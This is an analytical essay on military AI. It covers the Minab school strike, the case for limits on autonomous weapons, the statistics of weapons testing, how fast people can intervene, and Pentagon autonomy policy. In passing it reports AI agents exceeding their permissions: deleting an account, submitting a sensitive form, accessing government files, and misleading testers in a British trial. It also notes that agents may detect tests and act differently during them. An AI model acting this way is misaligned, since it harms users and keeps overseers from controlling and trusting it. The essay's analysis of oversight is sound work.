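Accounts of the AI's role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as ranking targets within Maven and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. According to the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final decision about what to attack and when. In that statement, he didn't say how much time or information they had.

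Even years later, military records may not be enough to answer such questions. In February 2024, a Central Command official said that machine learning had helped to identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. Yet when people asked about civilian deaths in Iraq that year, Hehir writes, the Pentagon answered that it could not determine whether it had used AI. If the Pentagon can't tell whether it used AI in a strike, it would struggle to show that anyone checked the AI's output.

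### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, on land that had once belonged to it.

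The Pentagon investigated the attack but has not released its findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. The fullest account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article in which unnamed officials involved in the investigation described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

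By 2017, walls and new entrances separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting that database, according to press reports summarised in a senators' letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Before the war, the military's databases carried warnings that its intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to move faster.

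Staff then entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken hours in earlier wars, now took minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. They made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Palantir said that finding faults in the underlying intelligence was not its responsibility and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. A person familiar with the matter said that the company later added a function to check for such faults.

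The Pentagon had another safeguard, teams that studied the civilian surroundings of proposed targets. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. If each review took an hour, which is a guess, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need almost six months. A review might have missed the school anyway, but the cuts made it impossible to review most targets with any care.

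People made the original mistake, and no public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed human analysts and argued that AI probably would not have made the same error. A closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Officials also told the New York Times (2026) that month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

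The later account gives the same source for the error but adds that overreliance on Maven helped it go unnoticed. This seems plausible, and the sources were close to the investigation. But they were anonymous, and some officials might prefer to shift some of the blame to a contractor's software. Without the full report, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much difference Maven made. Human reviewers had already missed the site's wrong label several times.

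UN investigators held the United States responsible. In September they found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Based on the available accounts, the Minab strike was an unintended engagement but not a case of runaway AI, because people had several opportunities to prevent it. The commanders who bypassed the warnings knew that the intelligence was old. An officer further down the chain, who saw only a Revolutionary Guard facility on a screen, may have had no real control over what happened.

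### Whether talk of rogue AI is a distraction

Within days of the strike, much of the coverage was about whether Claude had selected the school, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the attack. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Some critics think this focus on AI misses the point. More broadly, they think fears of machines rebelling draw attention away from AI that obeys its operators and kills people now.

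Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) makes this argument in its introduction to an interview with Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The interviewer contrasts a growing panic about an AI apocalypse with the use of AI to select targets in Gaza and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Sparrow emphasised that little about that drone was new, saying that people had chosen which gas station to attack and that the Harpy had long had a similar ability.

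Considerable evidence supports this criticism. No AI is known to have killed anyone by rebelling, while people have died in attacks planned with AI that did what its operators asked. The software had the wrong label for the school in Minab, so making it more obedient would not have saved the children there. A connected database, more reviewers or commanders who took warnings seriously might have saved them. Talk of rogue machines can also draw attention away from the people responsible for such choices. Lawfare similarly blamed the Pentagon's practices rather than the use of AI in targeting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, insists that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes even when nobody explicitly approved the strike.

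Others attribute both dangers to the same loss of effective oversight. Hehir treats automation bias and the pace of targeting as ways armed forces give up control, alongside the capsizing in the US Navy's drone boat tests. The article in Homeland Security Newswire argues that military AI could outpace human control simply by becoming so autonomous, adaptive and opaque that people can't predict what it will do.

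Comparing Minab with the British test of July 2026 supports this view. In both cases, people relied on a safeguard they had not checked. AISI's testers assumed the models' safety training would keep them away from outsiders, and some staff at Central Command assumed Maven would warn them about bad intelligence. Each time, someone with independent information, enough time and the authority to stop the operation could have prevented harm or caught the problem sooner.

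The two dangers still need partly different remedies. The errors in an outdated database are accidental, so more staff and better records would do a great deal to prevent another Minab. The agent in the British test misled people, so anyone supervising it would have needed evidence that the agent could not alter.

This difference will matter more if armed forces use AI to check targets as well as to propose them. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software that compares proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps. The Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents. An automatic comparison might well have found the school in Minab. But an officer who relies on an agent to make that comparison also has to know whether the agent made it and reported the result accurately.

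## The argument for limits and whether testing and shutdown can answer it

People who want to keep AI out of some military and security roles rarely spell out their whole argument. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI systems sometimes run away.
2. This can happen in military and security systems.
3. In those systems, the harm is grave and hard to undo.
4. Testing and shutdown mechanisms can't make the risk small enough.
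5. Limiting what AI may do in these roles lowers the risk at an acceptable cost.

The first premise is easier to accept than the rest of the argument. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company before anyone noticed, and the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy Hornet in 2003 nearly met the definition of runaway AI.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and to agree on common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he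 wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents.

Neither article mentions a request to keep AI out of military roles. Amodei's speech therefore supports the premises about danger but does not reach the conclusion. His request for better tests suggests that he expects testing to help. His company did refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons, but that was a separate dispute.

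The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, makes a fuller case for limits on weapons. In August 2026 it and the UN secretary-general jointly called for binding rules, warning that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people, and restrict the others. An ICRC representative told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

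The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives legal reasons for limiting autonomous weapons. Someone who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The law still requires a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, so the commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and time in which it is active. This may be feasible for warships, which remain military targets. It is much harder for a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, or for a soldier who may surrender at any moment.

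This reasoning applies even when the weapon does not malfunction. A drone that correctly recognises a soldier and attacks him just after he has dropped his rifle has worked as its makers intended. Part of the ICRC's case would therefore still hold even if engineers could prevent runaway behaviour altogether.

Donald Trump rejects the fears behind the argument. On 14 September 2026 he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new global controls at the UN Security Council, saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders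 warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Trump's first point barely weakens the case for limits on weapons. Accidents such as a Patriot battery firing at a friendly aircraft could justify limits even if every takeover scenario were fantasy. His point about China is more relevant, but it concerns the disadvantages of limits, not whether the danger exists.

### Whether the evidence applies to military systems

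Much military AI is narrow software. A Patriot battery's computer classifies objects on radar, and a Molniya drone looks for shapes such as propane tanks. Neither can write code, open accounts or persuade strangers, so the British test of AI agents in July 2026 provides almost no evidence about how these weapons will behave.

Sandboxx's *Why today's military AI isn't capable of 'going rogue'* (2023) made this objection soon after the story of the drone that "killed its operator" spread. It compared the imaginary drone to a machine that picks red marbles out of a bucket. If the machine also picks a few blue ones, people look for a fault in the sensor or the code rather than accuse it of rebelling. On this view, a drone that destroyed its operator's site along with the enemy's had made the same kind of error.

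The comparison is a good answer only to people who imagine angry machines, because runaway behaviour doesn't require a motive. Sandboxx accepted that poorly designed or poorly tested armed systems could kill in ways their operators did not intend. For narrow weapons, the best evidence is the record of malfunctions. The Patriot accidents involved a military system in a war, so they require no extrapolation from other systems or settings.

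Sandboxx also argued that AI could only handle narrowly defined tasks, which was a reasonable view in 2023, but armed forces now use general-purpose models. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions. The Pentagon's internal platform, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini and has since added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff use the platform, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*.

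Most of this is office work, such as summarising documents and researching suppliers. A chatbot that drafts memos has little opportunity to run away. Other uses are closer to combat. According to some accounts of the war with Iran, Claude ranked targets within the Maven system. Yeniçağ's *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*, a short Turkish newspaper article, reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has credited Grok with speeding up the analysis of munitions and targets in operations. The article gives no details of what Grok was allowed to do.

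The risk depends heavily on what a model is allowed to do. A military agent with the same tools, blocked tasks and light supervision as the agents in the 2026 incidents might well behave the same way. Without those tools, the model could still give an officer bad advice, but it couldn't attack anyone.

Military conditions could reduce the risk or increase it. An isolated network would keep an agent away from outsiders, but an enemy would constantly try to block what the agent was doing, so the agent would often find the approved route closed. Eurasia Review notes that Anthropic disclosed further cases of overstepping in October 2026, several of them from regular use rather than tests. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact.

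The armed forces may also use a different version of a model from the one that outsiders have tested. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), an article based on a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Commanders have good reason to want software that doesn't refuse lawful orders, and a model that refuses less won't necessarily exceed its instructions more. But retraining a model to change one behavior can change others, so tests of the civilian version can't show for certain how the military version will behave.

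The evidence for the second premise is therefore uneven. Malfunctioning military weapons have already killed people. For agents, the premise is plausible but rests on incidents outside military networks. Limits on military roles also wouldn't cover every danger to governments. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an agent developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. Keeping agents out of the Australian armed forces would not have prevented such a breach.

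The harm also varies with the role. Nobody can call back a missile, but an officer can correct a bad memo, and a supply clerk can usually reverse a mistaken order if somebody notices in time. So the third premise supports limits on particular roles but gives little support to a general ban on military AI.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 trials without a single failure. This sounds reassuring, but a weapon that occasionally fails could also pass 3,000 trials by luck. If p is the chance of failure in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

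(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an army that used the weapon 10,000 times would see ten failures on average. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the trials haven't ruled out a rate that high.

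To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure, which would take 82 years at 100 trials a day. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about one in 630. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials would have tested a different version, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

Whether a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the risk is low enough depends on the job. It may be acceptable for a drone that would fall into an empty sea, but it would be far too high for software that could launch nuclear missiles. People who say that testing can't make the risk "small enough" should say what level of risk they would accept. They should also compare the weapon with the people it would replace, since gunners make mistakes too and nobody tests them in 3,000 trials. That comparison is imperfect, because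 every copy of a weapon can share the same flaw.

Computers can simulate millions of trials cheaply, but a simulation tests the weapon only in the world as the simulation's designers imagine it. Real trials can also miss failures if they are too similar. Suppose the 3,000 trials consisted of 100 in each of 30 places, and whether the weapon fails depends mainly on the place. The trials are then closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the weapon might fail in as many as 10% of the places where an army could send it.

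Brittleness is a realistic concern for AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rapid drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways that a person would think irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training in more environments doesn't fully solve this. If developers train a weapon on many landscapes but keep adjusting it after trials in temperate Europe, it may get better there and worse in the tropics, where nobody has tested it.

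### Why an enemy weakens the results

The calculation also assumes that the weapon meets the same mix of situations in use as in the trials, but in war an enemy helps to choose them. The ICRC argues that hacking, false signals and other deliberate countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

An enemy might discover a way of painting civilian lorries that makes the weapon mistake them for missile launchers half the time. If 1% of the weapon's encounters involved such a lorry, it would attack about 50 of them in 10,000 encounters. An enemy who saw the trick working would use it more, perhaps to embarrass the other side with civilian deaths or to make it waste ammunition. If painted lorries made up 20% of encounters, the weapon would make about 1,000 wrong attacks. Trials without painted lorries would not have revealed the problem, however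 many were run.

Testers can respond by having a team play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. This is well worth doing, but the team can find only the tricks it thinks of, and a real enemy has good reason to keep its best ones secret until a war. Despite these limits, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks on autonomous weapons, urges states to keep a proposed requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments".

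Agents built on language models further complicate testing because, unlike a missile's guidance software, they may detect a test and behave differently during it.

### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop, but a continual learning system keeps updating itself with new data after an army starts using it. According to the article in Homeland Security Newswire, this undermines certification, the process by which an authority confirms that a weapon meets its requirements under specified conditions. Certification applies to the weapon as it was when tested, and after six months of learning from combat, the weapon is no longer the version that passed.

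An enemy could also teach the weapon to ignore tanks or attack ambulances by repeatedly showing it decoys or disguised vehicles. If something went wrong, it would be hard to say who was responsible. The commander authorised a weapon with a good record, the developers delivered one that worked, and neither chose what it learned after delivery.

The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, so a weapon that updated itself in this way every night would need a new review every day. The ICRC thinks a weapon that could change after an attack had begun would probably be unlawful in any circumstances, because its user could not foresee what it would do. It has a similar concern about complex swarms, which may behave in ways that nobody can predict from the behavior of any one member.

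However, a weapon whose software never changes will keep falling for the same decoy, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the performance of AI systems can also decline after deployment. Never updating a weapon is therefore unsafe too. A sensible compromise is to collect data in the field, retrain the software at a base, and test the new version before sending it out. This is slower than letting the weapon learn in the field, but people would have examined each version before it was used.

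This is mostly a future problem. The article in Homeland Security Newswire acknowledges that the drones used in Ukraine are not known to adapt to battlefield data.

### Whether people can stop a system in time

If tests can't rule out a failure, people might still stop the system when it fails. Eurasia Review breaks an intervention down into four steps, which are detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order, and confirming that it worked. The intervention protects people only if

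detecting + deciding + delivering + confirming < time until the harm

Take an air-defence gun that starts firing at a friendly aircraft and will hit it in 8 seconds. Suppose the crew need 6 seconds to notice that the target is wrong, 5 to decide, 2 to send the order to stop and 4 to check that the gun has obeyed. The total is 17 seconds, so the aircraft is gone before they have finished. (All these times are invented.)

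A stop order that works takes effect after 13 seconds, before anyone has confirmed it. The last 4 seconds, when the crew checks the result, matter if the order fails, because the crew must know it failed before they can try something else. In this example, even 13 seconds is too slow. A crew who noticed and decided twice as fast would still need 7.5 seconds to deliver the order, and the half second left would be too short to find out that it hadn't worked.

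A faster stop button would help very little here, because it would only speed up delivery of the stop command, and most of the delay usually comes from other steps. In the British test, stopping the agents took about an hour, but noticing them had taken three days. Detection could also become harder. AISI interviewed 25 experts about AI oversight and concluded that the foundations of that oversight are likely to erode unless somebody acts, according to Eurasia Review.

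Average response times can mislead too. Suppose 95 out of 100 interventions take 3.7 seconds and the other five take 30, perhaps because the operator is dealing with another alarm. The average is about 5 seconds, well below a limit of 8, but one intervention in 20 comes far too late. Eurasia Review therefore recommends that defence programmes measure how long it takes to withdraw a system's authority everywhere, including from any agents it has delegated work to, and report the slow cases separately.

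People have more time to intervene when harm develops slowly. An operator who learns that a logistics agent has redirected a convoy may have hours to turn it round. Human intervention is a good safeguard for such systems if somebody is monitoring them, but a poor one for weapons that act within seconds.

### The engineers' reply

Engineers can accept all of this and still think the argument for keeping AI out of whole roles goes too far. They would say a weapon doesn't have to be perfect if its design limits the damage a failure can do. They can restrict it to a small area, switch it off after a fixed time, introduce it gradually and make it switch to a safe mode when something looks wrong.

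*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), published by the US National Defense University, proposes granting autonomy one function at a time. Software that gathers and sorts intelligence could have considerable freedom, but a person would have to evaluate and approve each choice of target and each attack. The system would predict its own errors, have a way to abort the mission, and warn a human early enough to act before the damage. Annett and Giordano accept that this takes more time, but think the extra time improves judgement. They describe what such a system should do without showing that anyone can build one. A warning "before consequence" may also be impossible in an 8-second event, where human approval would mean little anyway.

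Limits that work without human intervention are more promising for fast weapons. A drone whose battery lasts ten minutes can't attack anything after that, even if nobody notices a fault or orders it to stop. Eurasia Review argues that when events move faster than people can act, someone must set limits in advance that the AI can't rewrite or bypass.

Separate safeguards can also avoid the need for millions of trials. Suppose a weapon chooses a wrong target at most once in 1,000 uses, and an independent device that blocks shots outside a fixed area also fails at most once in 1,000. The weapon would fire at a wrong target outside that area only if both failed, which would happen at most about once in a million uses. Testers could support that estimate with roughly 6,000 trials without a failure, 3,000 for each part, instead of 3 million.

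This calculation is weak because it assumes that the two parts fail independently. If both rely on satellite navigation, an enemy who fakes the signal could defeat them together. If just one in 100 of the weapon's failures had a cause that also disabled the blocking device, the combined failure rate would rise about tenfold, to around 1 in 100,000. Normal accident theory predicts such shared causes in complicated systems, and they are hard to find by testing each part separately.

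The rule for clean trials can guide how fast an army introduces a weapon. After n uses without a failure, the next m uses could contain about 3 × m/n failures on average. An army that followed 100 clean uses with 1,000 more could therefore see about 30 failures. If it only doubled its total uses at each stage, it could see about three per stage. The early stages should be held where a failure would hurt few people, such as an empty stretch of sea, although a clean record there is weaker evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city.

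Eurasia Review suggests testing AI agents for the behaviour that caused the trouble in 2026. It says evaluators should include tasks that an agent can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and fail any agent that finishes them. They should also withdraw permission halfway through a task to see whether everything stops. A new model, tool or permission would require a fresh assessment before the agent got more authority.

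Safe modes are harder to design for weapons than for most machines. A faulty lift can stop between floors without harming its passengers. An air-defence battery that stops firing during a missile attack may get its own crew killed, and an enemy who learned what triggers the safe mode could use it to disable the battery. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had a kind of safe mode, standby, and one shot down the Hornet after an operator took it off standby. Designers therefore have to decide whether firing wrongly or failing to fire is worse in each role, and the answer may differ between a quiet border and a battle.

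The ICRC supports many of these measures. It wants limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates and how many times it can attack, and it would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Where no one can intervene in time, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it. But it doesn't consider such a mechanism enough by itself. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that let a person stop the attack and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use that weapon instead.

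Mines provide some evidence of how far governments have trusted technical safeguards. A mine is a very crude autonomous weapon, since it explodes without further human action when something sets it off. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. For land mines, states agreed restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could remain active. Most states still thought these rules inadequate, and in 1997 they agreed to ban land mines that a person can set off, but not those meant for vehicles. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives over an area, exempts some weapons with fewer than ten of these explosives if each one seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself.

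Governments therefore found technical limits insufficient for mines that people set off, but later accepted them for some weapons aimed at objects. Mines are an imperfect comparison for drones, because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child and can lie in a field for decades, while a drone has cameras and a short flight. But a better sensor doesn't solve the problem of a soldier who surrenders just before the strike.

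The engineers' reply is strongest for weapons that attack missiles or warships in a small area, for a short time, with few civilians nearby. It is much weaker for weapons that search a city for people or keep learning during use. In both cases the safeguards work by restricting the weapon's role, so engineers and advocates of limits disagree mainly about how strict the limits should be. A drone allowed to fly for only ten minutes over an empty sea is also less useful to a commander than one that can search for targets for hours, and the enemy may have drones without such limits.

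## What limits would cost

Opponents of restriction argue that a force that requires human approval will lose soldiers, and perhaps wars, as a result, and that anyone who proposes limits should count those losses. They don't generally deny that autonomous weapons can fail.

Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argued in *AI Is Already at War* (2023) that the United States should adopt military AI faster because China was working hard to overtake it and might not accept the same ethical constraints, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. She disclosed that she had advised two companies whose AI the American military uses. She objected more to delay than to rules. She wanted strict testing, and wrote that when AI plays a role in the use of force, the bar for safety "must remain very high".

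### Speed, jamming and numbers

Some attacks are too fast for anyone to approve each defensive shot. Suppose 60 drones approach a ship together and will reach it in 90 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds to judge each drone could assess only nine in that time. If the rules required approval for every shot, the other 51 could get through and sink the ship.

The officer could instead authorise the defence as a whole and watch it work, as crews do with Aegis in its automatic mode. Speed is a good reason to allow this for weapons that shoot down missiles and drones, but not to let software choose which building to bomb, because a building doesn't move and a person has time to decide.

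A drone that depends on a radio link becomes useless when the enemy jams the signal, so both sides in Ukraine have added software that can finish an attack without the pilot. As a hypothetical example, if jamming stopped 80 of every 100 drones without the software but only 40 of every 100 with it, the software would triple the number that got through, from 20 to 60. In this example, an army that gave up the software would need three times as many drones for the same result, or would have to send soldiers.

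But such software can finish an attack on a target an operator has already chosen, so a limit that allowed this would preserve much of the benefit. Full autonomy has also been less useful so far than its supporters hoped. Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who assessed the Zaporizhzhia strike, said in November 2026 that the technology had not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

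Autonomy also lets a few people operate many machines. Flournoy points out that in a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home while American forces would travel long distances in smaller numbers. Large numbers of cheap drones could make up part of the difference. If each drone needed its own pilot, a force with 500 pilots could fly only 500 drones at once, however many it had.

### The mistakes people make

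People also kill the wrong targets because they tire, panic and misread what they see. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, shot down an airliner that their own system had reportedly identified correctly. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) defends comparing machines with real, fallible soldiers rather than ideal ones. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use even weapons that select and attack targets while nobody is supervising them.

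In a reply to Heller, Marta Bo disputes the "Humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) comparison, in which the machines are supposed to reach unprecedented accuracy. One problem with the comparison is that people choose a machine's training data, its targets and where it operates, so replacing the soldier doesn't remove their mistakes. The school in Minab would have been in the wrong database whether a pilot or a drone attacked it. Heller's standard is still the right one, since it makes no sense to reject a machine for errors that people make more often. But applying it requires evidence about a particular weapon in a particular role, not a general claim that machines are more accurate.

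### The Pentagon's position in 2026

The Pentagon thinks its existing policy is out of date. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Republican Senator Joni Ernst said that the armed forces were combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 anticipated. The directive, which is American policy, requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether his department had formally reviewed it.

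Michael didn't say whether it had, but replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He cited advancing technology, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted autonomous systems that could find and defeat mines. He also described an interceptor for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The interceptor would operate from space and try to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile separated into decoys and several munitions.

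These are good arguments against requiring human approval for every shot, but much weaker ones against the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, because mines and missiles are objects. The interceptor would also be dangerous, since software with 90 seconds to act might mistake a satellite launch for an attack. Michael acknowledged that risk would vary between systems and said that policy should account for this. He expected the rules to change more often than in the past.

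Ernst also described the Pentagon's request to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, more than 240 times as much. Most of this seems to correspond to a $53.6 billion request for drones and related systems. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $16.9 billion of that for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion, about 8%, was for "collaborative autonomy". The increase would therefore mainly buy very large quantities of equipment, much of which may still have human operators.

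The administration had asked for the $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority (MeriTalk). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill was unlikely to pass and said the administration would look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). The Senate's draft spending bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, a small fraction of the request. Michael had said in June that without the money, the Pentagon might sacrifice some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

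### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He said war was changing faster than the Pentagon's process for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He wants to test the new systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Testing in combat would reveal enemy tricks that no exercise includes, but the first failures would harm soldiers and civilians.

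The Autonomous Warfare Command had no commander as of early December. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon may also need help from Congress. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate's draft defence bill contains its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower purchasing powers. Support in the House looked doubtful, according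 to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the command's start-up money was also supposed to come from the failing reconciliation bill.

### Hill and Gerras's case for "empowered" military AI

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further than the Pentagon does in public. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), they argue that the United States should lead in developing "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They accept that this is frightening, but they think fear leads people to confuse what AI should not do with what it cannot do. They also think moral objections have rarely stopped new weapons.

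They give three reasons to doubt that people will stay at the centre of military decisions. Human intelligence has biological limits that machines need not share. Human approval will be too slow for future wars. And Russia and China have strong motives to remove people from the process. Their working-age populations are shrinking, their rulers may fear a coup by their own soldiers, and both countries fear an American lead.

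Hill and Gerras develop the second reason more fully in their preceding essay, which compares officers to Lucille Ball's character in a television comedy who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides the unwrapped chocolates in her hat, and the supervisor, seeing none, orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise similarly. An officer might approve a hundred recommendations as a package, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions need approval. The machine would then be making the decisions, even though the armed forces would still claim to have a human in the loop.

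This is a convincing account of how human approval can become empty, and some of it resembles what happened before the Minab strike, but it doesn't show that human approval should be removed. Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the flow of targets, which is true when missiles are approaching. An air force that has spent years compiling a list of fixed targets can slow down or hire more reviewers.

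They also cite Perrow's theory of normal accidents to show how an officer's shortcuts could spread through a tightly coupled system. But the theory applies equally if the officer is removed, and then nobody would be there to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

Officers may not defer to AI as much as Hill and Gerras predict. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than civilians did, though they faced nothing like the pressure of a battle.

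Other military writers want to improve the partnership between people and machines. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should focus less on a model's reliability alone and more on how well it fits into a team with people. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also opposes prohibiting military AI, but insists that commanders must take responsibility for their decisions. It warns that layers of calculation can become a "moral car wash", letting leaders treat violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. This objection would apply even to a machine that outperformed every general.

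A more technical reply is that language models lacked reliable calculation, spatial reasoning and long-term memory in experiments with staff officers at the Army War College, according to Military Strategy Magazine. This is probably the weakest reply, because Hill and Gerras never claimed that the models of 2024 were ready. Newer models are also far better at mathematics, and developers can connect them to mapping software and databases.

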